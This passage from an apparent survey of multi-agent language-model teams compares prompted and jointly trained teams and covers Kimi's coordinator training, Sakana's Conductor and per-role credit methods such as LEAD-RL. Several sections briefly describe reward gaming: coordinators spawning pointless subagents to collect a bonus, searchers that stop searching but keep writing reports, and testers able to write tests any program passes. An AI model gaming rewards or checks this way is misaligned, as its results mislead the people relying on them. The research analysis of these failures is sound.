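The cost helps explain why a developer would use a team this large without training it as a team. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) values these at $15 million, using the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the tokens for the Navier–Stokes problem cost $6.5 million.

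In joint training, a group of eight attempts of this size would cost $52 million at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI's own costs are probably well below that, but even a tenth as much would be a lot to spend on one problem in one update. Developers who want to train very large teams will probably have to use much shorter tasks or much smaller teams, and hope that what the agents learn carries over to longer tasks and larger teams.

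### Why prompting is convenient

A developer can change one part of a prompted team without changing the others. OpenAI could switch to a better model in the middle of a project because the team's organisation did not depend on particular weights. In a jointly trained team, some of the organisation is in the weights, so a developer may have to repeat the training for the next model.

Separate parts are also easier to test. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a simple harness in which a lead agent gives tasks to workers, and changed one design choice at a time. Most of their experiments used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents get a working program and its documentation, but not its code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the result.

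Teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. A lead agent that delegated only the planning, then wrote and tested the code itself, scored as well as one that delegated all three stages, at half the cost. Planning on ProgramBench mostly means trying out the original program to learn what it does, which many workers can do in parallel. When workers write the code, the lead has to fit more separate files together, and adding workers beyond four brought little further improvement.

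The planners could also run on a cheaper model. A Sol lead with planners running on Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored below a single Sol agent and cost more. Samway and colleagues could compare these designs by changing a setting and rerunning the benchmark. With jointly trained teams, they would have needed a separate training run for each design.

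Some failures are just as easy to fix. When the lead could continue working while its workers ran, it often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. As a result, it scored about 6 points lower than a lead that had to wait. More detailed instructions to collect every report first eliminated the difference.

The detailed instructions that fixed this also slowed the team, from 1.4 times as long as a single agent to 3.1 times. Teams whose lead had to wait for each worker took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long. Parallel work therefore doesn't guarantee a shorter wait, and training that rewards speed has plenty of room to make prompted teams faster.

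Prompts need upkeep because instructions that suited one model may not suit the next, as Anthropic's advice for Opus 5.5 shows. The best way to organise a team also depends on the task. On Commit0-Lite, where agents rebuild software libraries from an outline that already contains the file layout, Samway and colleagues found that workers helped most when they wrote code rather than plans. A developer has to discover such differences and write rules for them, whereas a trained team could in principle learn when to use each approach.

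### Prompted teams against independent agents

Wang and colleagues compared prompted teams with the best-of-N baseline, using the same number of agents for each. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips, formal mathematics and finding ways to exploit a browser. Each agent ran for 12 hours on Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and could check its score without limit. Team members had no manager or assigned roles, but could post and read notes on a shared forum.

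The average score of one team of ten was 10% higher than the expected best score of ten separate agents. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its score was 27% higher on average across all 12. The largest difference was on Carleson Formalization, a task where agents write a formal proof. The best team scored 54.8 out of 100 on it, and the best separate agent scored 19.0. So cooperation can give prompted agents gains that best-of-N does not.

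A team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, by margins of 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, it even did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. A simple statistical model explains much of this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is

expected best = μ + σ × a_N

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and a_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. This maximum grows slowly: a₁ = 0, a₁₀ ≈ 1.54 and a₁₀₀ ≈ 2.51.

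On a graph node classification task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 is 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten teams is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1. The expected gain is 13%, and the measured gain was 17%. One team of 100 makes a single attempt, so it can't benefit from picking the best of several and can win only if its average is much higher. But average scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents.

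This decline may come from poor coordination, which training could correct, or the agents may have run out of useful ways to divide the task. OpenAI's project ran several groups with different approaches, which kept some of the benefit of separate attempts, and then shared the best ideas between them.

Wang and colleagues also tried teams of ten in which a manager assigned the work, and these did worse than the teams without one. Anthropic's research system and the coding teams of Samway and colleagues both have a lead agent. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show how hard it is to predict which organisation will work best. A team without a manager could suit a task where all the agents work on the same scored solution, while a lead may be necessary when one agent has to combine many findings into a report.

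### What goes wrong between agents

To measure how much performance agents lose by having to communicate, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone. They split the information in each puzzle between two copies of the same model so that neither half was enough. The two copies could exchange messages up to 50 times before giving an answer. The collaboration tax is

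tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of the pair

A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair has a tax of 0.3, or a third of its solo score. The single agent could also review its answer once, so that the pair would not gain an unfair advantage from repeated discussion.

Across 11 models from seven companies, the weakest scored about half as well working together as they did alone. More capable models lost less, although even the best lost some. All the models lost most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a map when each agent sees a different part. One agent might count rows from the top and the other from the bottom, and a single misunderstanding can ruin the rest of the path.

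Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four habits. Agents made up facts that neither half of the puzzle contained, did not ask their partner for missing information, did not combine the two halves before answering, and accepted a proposed answer without working it out again. Most failed conversations showed at least two of these habits. Adding one instruction to the prompt against each habit removed a substantial part of the tax. This suggests that the models could already do the reasoning, since such simple instructions would not have helped much otherwise.

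These results support joint training less strongly than they may seem. The models already had the skills to avoid many of the failures but did not use them reliably without a reminder. Joint training could make them use those skills reliably, but so could better prompts or training on single-agent tasks that reward careful checking. The design of the puzzles also favours the single agent, because all the information fits easily into one context. A team has an advantage on research questions that require reading hundreds of pages, but these tests don't measure it.

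*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies fourteen failure modes and divides them into problems with the system's design, problems between agents and problems with checking the result. Some of these can be addressed without joint training. A developer can rewrite a badly specified role, and a better automatic test may catch errors that the agents miss. The best candidates for joint training are the failures between agents that remain after such repairs.

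### Whether stronger agents need teams less

If single agents become good enough, developers may have little reason to solve coordination problems. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations and found that the gains from using a team shrink as the single agent improves. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On tasks that were easy for the model, separate agents soon reached the top score, so a team could add little.

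On tasks that were still hard for the stronger model, though, teams clearly beat separate agents. Samway and colleagues found larger gains on the easier ProgramBench tasks than on the harder ones, so the gain does not simply rise with difficulty. Both results make sense if teams help most with tasks just beyond what one agent can do, since a single agent can manage easier tasks and much harder ones may be too hard for a team as well.

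On this view, better models change which tasks need a team without removing the need for one. Anthropic's BrowseComp results fit this view, since the team's advantage grew while the single agent improved. So does OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, where the company used its strongest model and still ran about 10,000 copies. Stronger agents are a good reason to expect fewer teams on today's tasks, but developers keep moving on to harder ones.

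Cheap models are another reason to use teams. Wang and colleagues compared teams of agents running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with five separate agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. At equal cost, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. A developer with a limited budget may therefore prefer a team of weaker agents to a few strong ones.

The falling collaboration tax and the success of simple instructions suggest that better single models and better prompts will remove many of the obvious failures without joint training. Joint training has more to offer where developers do not know what instructions to write, for example on how to keep a team of 100 from doing worse than a team of 64, when to give up on an approach, or which of a million messages another group should read. OpenAI's researchers made some of these decisions themselves, but a stronger model might learn to make them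 without training in a team.

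## Kimi Agent Swarm: training only the coordinator

In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a model trained with reinforcement learning to coordinate subagents. It can start up to 100 of them, and it decides how many to use and what each should do. The training method, which Moonshot calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), updates the coordinator's weights and leaves the subagents frozen. Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public example of trained coordination.

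### How the coordinator learns to delegate

The coordinator has an ordinary agent's search, browsing and programming tools, plus two more. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt (standing instructions) that the coordinator writes. The other gives that subagent a task. The coordinator can launch many subagents at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

One training attempt has four steps:

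1. The coordinator reads the task and decides whether to work alone or create subagents.
2. Any subagents work in parallel. They run on a fixed copy of the model, saved at an earlier point in its training.
3. The coordinator reads the reports, starts more subagents if it wants to, and submits an answer.
4. A grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm updates the weights using only the tokens the coordinator wrote.

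The *Kimi K2.5* report gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is ambiguous credit, because a shared reward would reinforce some bad work and discourage some good work. The second is instability, because the coordinator would have to adapt to subagents that kept changing as they learned. Frozen subagents produce the same range of results for the same assignment throughout training, so what the coordinator learns about them stays true.

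Even with the subagents frozen, the coordinator's reward depends partly on their luck. If a plan needs five subagents to succeed and each does so 90% of the time, a flawless plan still fails 41% of the time, and each failure counts against the coordinator. Training therefore still has to average over many attempts to tell good plans from lucky ones. But the coordinator can learn to guard against errors, for example by giving two subagents the same question.

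Moonshot saves computation by starting the coordinator's training with small subagents and switching to larger ones later. Its training software can run up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, and any task can start further tasks. Moonshot could therefore already run whole teams during training, and its stated reasons for freezing the subagents concern problems with learning rather than limits of the software.

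The training tasks are hard for one agent to finish within its step limit. Some require searching many independent sources, and others require following several lines of reasoning before combining them. Moonshot also included tasks with long documents and large batches of downloads. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, so it has to learn that doing so helps.

### Two temporary bonuses

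The coordinator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards the proportion of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the sizes of the two bonuses.

The bonus for creating subagents prevents what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the coordinator falls back on doing everything with one agent. Suppose that early in training a single agent succeeds 50% of the time, while delegated attempts succeed only 40% of the time because the coordinator still writes poor assignments. If only the result were rewarded, the coordinator would learn to stop delegating before it got good at it. If success is worth 1 and delegating adds a bonus of 0.2, delegated attempts average a reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a single agent, so the coordinator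 keeps practising delegation.

However, the coordinator can also collect this bonus by starting many pointless subagents, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The bonus for finished subtasks discourages this, because subagents with confused or impossible assignments tend not to finish. But a coordinator that hands out trivial subtasks could still earn both bonuses without helping the team.

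Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. Suppose that, later in training, the coordinator meets a kind of task where working alone succeeds 80% of the time and delegating 70%. A permanent bonus of 0.2 for delegating would still make its average reward higher, at 0.9 against 0.8, and would lower the team's accuracy by ten percentage points. With both bonuses gone, the reward depends only on the result, so the coordinator can learn to work alone when that is better.

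Moonshot reports that accuracy on the training tasks and the amount of parallel work both rose smoothly during training. The rise in parallel work is weak evidence that parallel work helps, because training initially rewarded it. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the coordinator learned something useful, although a single agent trained on the same tasks would probably have improved too.

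### Counting critical steps

Once the bonuses are gone, the main pressure to work in parallel comes from a limit on critical steps. These are the steps in the longest chain that has to happen one after another. Moonshot divides an attempt into stages. In each stage the coordinator acts, and any subagents it starts run side by side, so the stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (coordinator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

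Suppose a task requires looking up 12 companies, at 10 steps each, and then writing the answer in one step. A coordinator that delegates the lookups needs one more step to assign them.

| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 121 | 121 |
| Four subagents with 3 companies each | 122 | 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 |
| Four subagents, one with 9 companies and three with 1 each | 122 | 1 + 90 + 1 = 92 |
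| Twelve subagents with 1 company each | 122 | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |

If the limit is 40 critical steps, only the two even splits finish in time. Adding ten idle subagents would not help, because the slowest working subagent would take as long as before. The limit therefore gives the coordinator an incentive to divide work equally, even when its reward depends only on the result.

Critical steps are an imperfect measure of time, because loading a slow web page counts the same as a quick calculation. They also leave out cost, since twelve subagents that each read the same background material would use far more tokens than one agent but could still take fewer critical steps. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* warns that swarm tasks use several times as much credit as ordinary agent tasks.

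### Results against a single agent

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an in-house test. In WideSearch, agents collect large sets of facts. Its score, item-level F1, combines the share of collected items that are correct with the share of required items that were found. The in-house test covers open-ended web research, mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing more than 100,000 words.

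| Test | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | not reported | 79.0% |
| In-house test | 41.6% | not reported | 58.3% |

Most of the swarm's 17.8-point lead on BrowseComp comes from the way the single agent handled its context. In the runs that scored 60.6%, a task counted as a failure if the agent's text exceeded the 256,000-token limit. With simple context management, where the harness discards the history when the text gets too long and the agent carries on, the score rose to 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm handles long contexts more gracefully, since each subagent keeps its own context and passes on only what matters.

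The swarm could also use much more computation. On BrowseComp, the coordinator was limited to 15 steps and each subagent to 100, so a coordinator with ten subagents could use up to 1,015 steps. Moonshot did not compare the swarm with separate agents using the same number of tokens, so the gain from cooperation is unknown.

Moonshot also did not test the same swarm with a coordinator that hadn't been trained with PARL. This is the most important missing comparison, because some of the gain may come from the tools and the harness alone. Anthropic's teams beat its single agents on BrowseComp by 2.8 to 5.3 points, though Anthropic has not disclosed any joint training. Kimi's lead over the agent with context management is about the same size. The BrowseComp scores therefore don't show whether PARL added a lot to accuracy or almost nothing.

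The swarm's advantage in speed is much larger. On WideSearch, it reached the same scores as a single agent 3 to 4.5 times faster. To score 30%, the single agent took about 1.8 units of time and the swarm 0.6. To score 70%, the single agent took more than 7 and the swarm about 1.6. The gap widens because a single agent has to run every extra search one after another.

In tests by Samway and colleagues, by contrast, prompted coding teams took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent. Training under a limit on critical steps may have taught Kimi's coordinator to avoid such delays. But the tasks also differ, and it is easier to look up separate facts in parallel than to write parts of one program in parallel. Testing a prompted coordinator on WideSearch would have shown how much of the speed came from training.

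Written rules can still influence a trained coordinator. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, K2.5 had to make a web page from 24 hours of video-game recordings in 32 files. It started one subagent per file, then nine more to extract short clips. The model's reasoning refers to an instruction file with a rule to use parallel subagents for large videos, so this delegation may not have been learned in training.

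### Whether later Kimi models still freeze the subagents

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 tool calls per task. It still freezes the subagents and trains only the coordinator, according to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page that compares the coordinator to a coach and the subagents to players.

The evidence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is weaker. *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says K3 now powers the swarm, and it still describes the subagents as frozen. But much of its technical explanation repeats the K2.6 page, and its description of PARL still refers to K2.6. Moonshot may have updated the model's name without revising the explanation.

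It is unclear whether Moonshot still freezes the subagents in K3. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), covers reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but does not mention the swarm. According to study notes on the report by Diogenes / Oratis (*Kimi K3*), Moonshot trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning and then taught one model to imitate them all. That process is compatible with either frozen or trained subagents.

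K3 also weakens one reason for having a swarm. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that the model scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with a context of a million tokens and no context management. Compressing the context when it grew long raised the score to 91.2%, a gain of only 0.8 points, whereas context management had added 14.3 points for K2.5. At least on this test, an agent that rarely runs out of context has less to gain from spreading its reading over many subagents.

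Speed and work that exceeds even a million tokens are still good reasons to use a team of agents. In one example from the K3 launch post, more than 20 subagents worked in parallel to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events.

The maximum size of a deployed swarm is also poor evidence about training, because a coordinator could learn with ten subagents and then direct 300. Zhang treats the figures of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps as Moonshot's report about its product, not as an independently checked record of how it trained the model.

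The attempts that academic researchers can test openly are much shorter and cheaper than those behind these product figures. There is also little research on training coordinators. Among the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 23 direct the training signal at individual agents and only 8 at the coordinator. As of May 4, 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision of when to stop. A bad decision about when to stop could be expensive when a coordinator can start 300 subagents.

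Benchmarks for coordinators have since started to appear. *SwarmBench* (2026), published in August, tests how well language models coordinate swarms. The coordinator chooses each subagent's role, tools, instructions and underlying model. Outside researchers could use a shared test like this to compare trained and prompted coordinators with the same subagents, a comparison missing from Moonshot's results.

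### The Conductor and closed weights

The Japanese company Sakana AI trained a coordinator to choose among models from several companies. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) gave the Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, a pool of seven workers to direct. Three were leading commercial models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The rest were open models, all larger than the Conductor.

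The Conductor writes a whole plan at once, as three lists: the subtasks, the worker assigned to each, and the earlier answers each worker may read. For a programming problem, it might assign one worker to devise an algorithm and another to read it and write the code. A plan has up to five steps, which run in order, and the last worker's output becomes the answer.

Unlike the basic Conductor, Kimi's coordinator can change its plan as reports come in. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version of the Conductor that can name itself as a worker. When it does, it receives its earlier plan and the result, and can either write a new plan or accept the answer.

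The reward is 0 for a plan the software cannot read, 0.5 for a readable plan with a wrong final answer, and 1 for a correct answer. Training used only 960 problems and 200 updates of 256 samples each. If each sample is one plan, that makes 51,200 plans and at most 256,000 calls to the workers. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this efficiency to the strong workers, which often reach a correct answer even from a clumsy plan and so give the Conductor successes to learn from. Early in training, the Conductor assigned work sensibly but rarely had it checked. By the end, it used some workers to plan and others to verify and refine the results.

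Across seven tests of mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning, the Conductor averaged 77.3%, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. About two fifths of this gain needs no teamwork, because using only the best worker for each test would have averaged 75.8%.

On the four tests closest to its training problems, the Conductor also beat individual workers that could revise their own answers up to five times, and four earlier methods for combining the same workers. Because these comparisons give the single models some extra computation, they are better evidence for learned coordination than Moonshot's comparisons. However, the tests consist of short questions with known answers, and coordinating work on those is much easier than coordinating hours of research.

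Sakana could not have trained this team end to end, even with a better method of credit assignment, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of these models private. Moonshot had the weights of all its agents but chose to freeze the subagents.

This obstacle will probably last longer than the technical ones. A developer that wants to train every member of a team has to build its own models, use open ones, or persuade the owners of closed models to cooperate. Developers that combine several companies' best models are therefore likely to keep training only the coordinator, even if joint training becomes cheap and stable. Demand for mixed teams may well grow. Zhang notes that K2.6 came with an early version of Claw Groups, a feature that coordinates agents from different companies.

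When a team uses other companies' models, those companies can also update or withdraw them without warning. To prepare for this, Nielsen and colleagues briefly trained the Conductor further, letting it use only a random subset of workers for each question. It learned to adapt its plans to whichever workers were available. Adapting would be harder for a jointly trained team, because its members learn habits that suit particular teammates.

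### What frozen subagents cannot learn

Training only the coordinator can make a team better at dividing the work, but not at carrying out the parts. How much this matters depends on how far good instructions can compensate. Kimi's coordinator writes a system prompt for every subagent, so if its subagents keep leaving out their sources, it can learn to ask for them. In the puzzles of Sun, Wang and colleagues, a few simple instructions recovered a substantial part of the performance lost by working in pairs. A trained coordinator could discover such instructions by itself and choose different ones for each task.

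Instructions take up space in the subagent's context, though, and subagents don't always follow them. They can also only bring out behaviour that the frozen model is already capable of, and some useful habits are hard to describe. For example, a subagent that has read 50 pages must decide which details to report, and the right choice depends on what the coordinator will do with them. A subagent could learn to choose well if it were trained on which reports led to good final answers, but a frozen subagent gets no such training.

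A developer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by training in rounds. In each round the coordinator would learn with frozen subagents, and the developer would then replace them with a newer frozen copy of the model. The subagents would improve from one round to the next, but mostly at whatever the rest of the model's training rewards. They may get better at research without getting better at writing reports that help a coordinator, unless some of that training rewards such reports.

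Freezing the subagents may have made training more stable, but the K2.5 report does not measure the gain. It includes no run in which the subagents also learned, so readers cannot tell whether joint training would have failed or only needed more care. Moonshot had a product to release, and freezing the subagents was a sensible way to reduce the risk. That choice is only weak evidence that joint training would not have worked, and several research teams have tried joint training by giving each role separate credit.

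## Research teams trained with separate credit for each role

Two systems from late 2026 train a leader and its subagents together but don't give every agent the same training signal. MultiAgent-OPD, from Alibaba and Zhejiang University, uses a teacher model to guide the agents that search. LEAD-RL, from Ant Group and three Chinese universities, uses a judge model to decide which subagents should get credit or blame for the team's result. In both systems, the agents answer questions by searching for information, so a subagent can write a good report even when the team gets the answer wrong.

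### A teacher for the searching agents

In MultiAgent-OPD, the leader splits a question into subtasks and assigns them to searchers, over several rounds if necessary. Each searcher writes queries, reads the three passages that each query returns, and then writes a report. The leader chooses which reports to pass on, and an answerer writes a short answer from those reports. All three roles run on one model with 4 billion parameters.

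Sun and colleagues train this team in two stages. The first stage has no leader. One searcher researches the whole question, one answerer reads its report, and reinforcement learning rewards both for a correct answer. The searcher also gets a small bonus for searching, worth up to a tenth of its reward. Sun and colleagues then freeze this model and use it as the teacher in the second stage, where the full team starts again from the original model. Each role now has its own signal:

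| Role | Training signal in the second stage |
|---|---|
| Leader | 0.9 × team success + 0.1 × search activity, capped at six search steps |
| Answerer | Whether each of its five candidate answers is correct |
| Searchers | How the teacher's probability for each token compares with the student's |

The leader's reward is compared across five attempts at the same question, and the answerer's five candidates are compared with each other. For a searcher that writes token a after the text h, the advantage is

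A = 0.01 × ln(π_teacher(a | h) / π_student(a | h))

Suppose the student gives the next word of a query a probability of 0.10. If the teacher gives it 0.30, the advantage is 0.01 × ln 3 ≈ +0.011, and the update makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −0.007. One clipped PPO update then applies all three kinds of advantage to the shared weights.

This technique is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for text that the student itself wrote. Every searcher token gets a signal, even when all five attempts fail and the group comparison provides none. But the signal only reflects what the teacher would have written, so a token can match the teacher perfectly without helping the team.

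Sun and colleagues tested the systems on 5,000 questions from seven datasets, with four attempts per question. An answer had to match a reference answer exactly, apart from details such as punctuation.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained searcher and answerer | 25.09% |
| Untrained team with a leader | 28.60% |
| Team whose searchers learn from a judge's scores | 34.62% |
| Trained searcher and answerer (the teacher) | 36.07% |
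| Tree-GRPO, the best of five other trained search systems | 37.37% |
| MultiAgent-OPD | 38.68% |

The team outscored its own teacher by an average of 2.61 points, with a 95% interval of 1.49 to 3.73. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, because the study has only one trained version of each system. The average gives Bamboogle, a dataset of 125 questions, the same weight as datasets of more than 800. Without Bamboogle, the lead is 1.8 points. The team did better than its teacher on all four datasets that require combining facts from several sources, and slightly worse on two of the three with simpler questions.

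The team also made more searches per question (5.39 versus 2.86) and read more tokens (9,172 versus 3,886) than the searcher and answerer alone. Two runs of the simpler system would therefore make about as many searches as one run of the team. Sun and colleagues did not compare the systems at equal resource use.

It's also unclear how much the agents learned about working together. When only the leader and answerer were trained directly and the searchers got no training signal, the team scored 29.82%, barely more than the untrained team. When an untrained model served as the teacher, the team scored 29.50%. So most of the improvement depended on search skills that the teacher had learned without a leader. Among the untrained systems, adding a leader raised the score by 3.51 points, more than the gap between the trained team and its teacher. The team's structure could therefore explain the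 whole gap. Running the teacher's weights in every role, without the second stage of training, would have tested this, but the study does not report such a run.

Training the searchers on the final answer alone produced the worst result. That team scored 17.78%, far below the untrained one, because its searchers stopped searching but kept writing reports. Between updates 300 and 400, the share of attempts with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%.

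This collapse is a serious warning about shared outcome rewards, but it doesn't prove that a teacher is necessary. The collapsed version also lacked the small search bonus that searchers had in the first stage, where learning from outcomes worked well, so restoring that bonus might have prevented the collapse without a teacher.

### Judging each report

The judge in Sun and colleagues' comparison ran on the same small model as the agents, and its verdict made up half of each searcher's reward. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stronger judge for a narrower task. In its system, LEAD-RL, the main agent can search by itself or send out up to 16 subagents, each with a written brief. The main agent and subagents share one policy.

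The judge is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. For each report, it reads the question, the correct answer, the brief and the evidence that the subagent found. It does not see the team's final answer. It then gives the report one of three labels:

- **Helpful** reports contain accurate, supported information that advances the research. Ruling out a plausible candidate counts.
- **Harmful** reports make a confident claim that is seriously misleading.
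- **Neutral** covers everything else, including any label in which the judge's stated confidence is below 0.8.

The team's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Comparing the rewards of four attempts at the same question gives each attempt an advantage A. The main agent gets A. A subagent gets max(A, 0) if its report was helpful, A if it was neutral, and min(A, 0) if it was harmful. The subagent's value is then multiplied by w/n, where w falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training and n is the number of subagents in the attempt with nonzero values. Dividing by n stops attempts with many subagents from dominating the update. The update uses clipping, as in PPO, but treats each agent's whole history as a unit.

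One question in the study, for example, asks for the number of extras (runs not credited to a batter) in a 1980s cricket match that the agent has to identify from clues. The main agent sent five subagents to check one match each. Four ruled out their match, and the fifth found the right one, which had 34 extras.

An attempt could fail even if the subagent with the right match still reports 34 extras and three others correctly rule out their matches. The last subagent might confidently claim that its match fits all the clues and had 25 extras, leading the main agent to answer 25. If only one of the four attempts at this question succeeds, A is +1.73 for that attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, including this one.

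| Agent in the failed attempt | Label | Shared credit | LEAD-RL with w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | none | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Subagent that found the right match | helpful | −0.58 | 0 |
| Three subagents that ruled out theirs | helpful | −0.58 each | 0 each |
| Subagent that backed the wrong match | harmful | −0.58 | −0.58 × 0.4/1 ≈ −0.23 |

When a search finds the answer but the attempt still fails, shared credit would discourage that search. LEAD-RL neither discourages nor rewards it, since a failed attempt has no positive advantage to pass on, so the reward has to come from an attempt that succeeded. If the same good report appears in all four attempts and only one succeeds, shared credit adds up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0, while LEAD-RL's total is +1.73 before weighting, which reinforces the good search.

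Two gaps remain. First, if all four attempts fail, A is zero for every agent, so the model learns nothing even from an excellent report. The teacher in MultiAgent-OPD still provides a signal in that case. Second, the main agent gets −0.58 for everything it wrote, including its sensible decision to check five matches in parallel.

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, on the web-search test BrowseComp. All three kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same model, which had already learned to imitate examples through supervised training.

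| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.50% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Then main agent only | 70.39% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Then all agents, shared credit | 71.00% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Then all agents, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

The gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. LEAD-RL needed 24.5% fewer critical steps than joint training with shared credit, although the reward did not favour short attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports save the main agent from searching again, but they did not test this directly.

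The accuracy gain over supervised training is only one point, which is smaller than the standard error of each score (about 1.2 points, given BrowseComp's 1,266 questions). LEAD-RL also trained for 60 updates, while the other two trained for about 35, so Wu and colleagues had more versions of it to choose from. After 30 updates, both joint methods answered about 55% of their training questions correctly, but LEAD-RL used 41.5% fewer critical steps.

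Most of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. The original Ling model scored 58.0% with subagents. Supervised training added 14.5 points, and LEAD-RL added one more. Over the whole process, the model did learn to use subagents, which lowered its accuracy by 1 point before training and raised it by 7 points afterwards. But the much larger Qwen3.8-Max gained 9.1 points from subagents in the same harness without any of this training. Joint training may help smaller models catch up on a skill that the strongest models already have.

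### Fairer comparisons between agents

A teacher or judge is a lot of machinery. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, change only the formula for the advantage. The whole team still gets one reward R, but each agent k has its own mean and standard deviation:

A_k = (R − μ_k) / σ_k

These are taken over the agent's actions rather than over attempts, so an attempt in which the agent acts four times counts four times.

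Suppose one of five attempts succeeds. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the usual formula gives +2 for the success and −0.5 for each failure. If an agent acts four times in the successful attempt and once in each of the others, four of its eight actions get +2 and four get −0.5. The average is +0.75, which is positive only because the agent acted more often in the successful attempt. If the mean and standard deviation are instead calculated over the agent's own eight actions, both are 0.5, the values become +1 and −1, and the average is zero.

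The offset also makes updates larger and more erratic. Feng and colleagues show that the expected squared size of an agent's update grows mainly with

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the values for the whole group. In the example this is (0.25 + 0.09) / 0.16 ≈ 2.1. Separate averages bring it back to 1.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a team with a verifier, a searcher and an answerer. When each ran on its own copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, the team scored 28.0% across seven search datasets with ordinary training, because it learned to avoid calling the searcher. With separate averages it scored 43.8%, slightly better than a single trained agent at 42.1%. The gains were smaller in the other three search set-ups, at 1.1 to 2.4 points, and on mathematics, at 2.2 to 4.5 points. The paper's headline improvement of 15.2% on search is relative, and most of it comes from the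 run in which the team avoided the searcher.

This method doesn't identify which agent caused the result. In the cricket example, the subagent that found the right match would still get a negative advantage. The method also doesn't always prevent collapse, since Sun and colleagues were already normalising rewards separately for each role when their searchers stopped searching. Feng and colleagues themselves list assigning credit across agents and turns as an unsolved problem.

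*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also circulated as *Stronger Together*, compares single actions instead of whole attempts because prompts differ by role and turn. For each agent at each turn, the method samples four candidate actions, scores them, compares them only with each other, and continues from the best. With two agents and four turns, this takes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 actions, the same number as four complete attempts.

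Each action's reward is a team score plus a score for the agent's own job. In a team of a coder and a tester, the team score is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's own score is also its program's pass rate, while the tester's own score depends on whether a correct reference program passes the tests the tester wrote. A tester could get a perfect individual score by writing tests that any program would pass, so the team score has to make up for this weakness.

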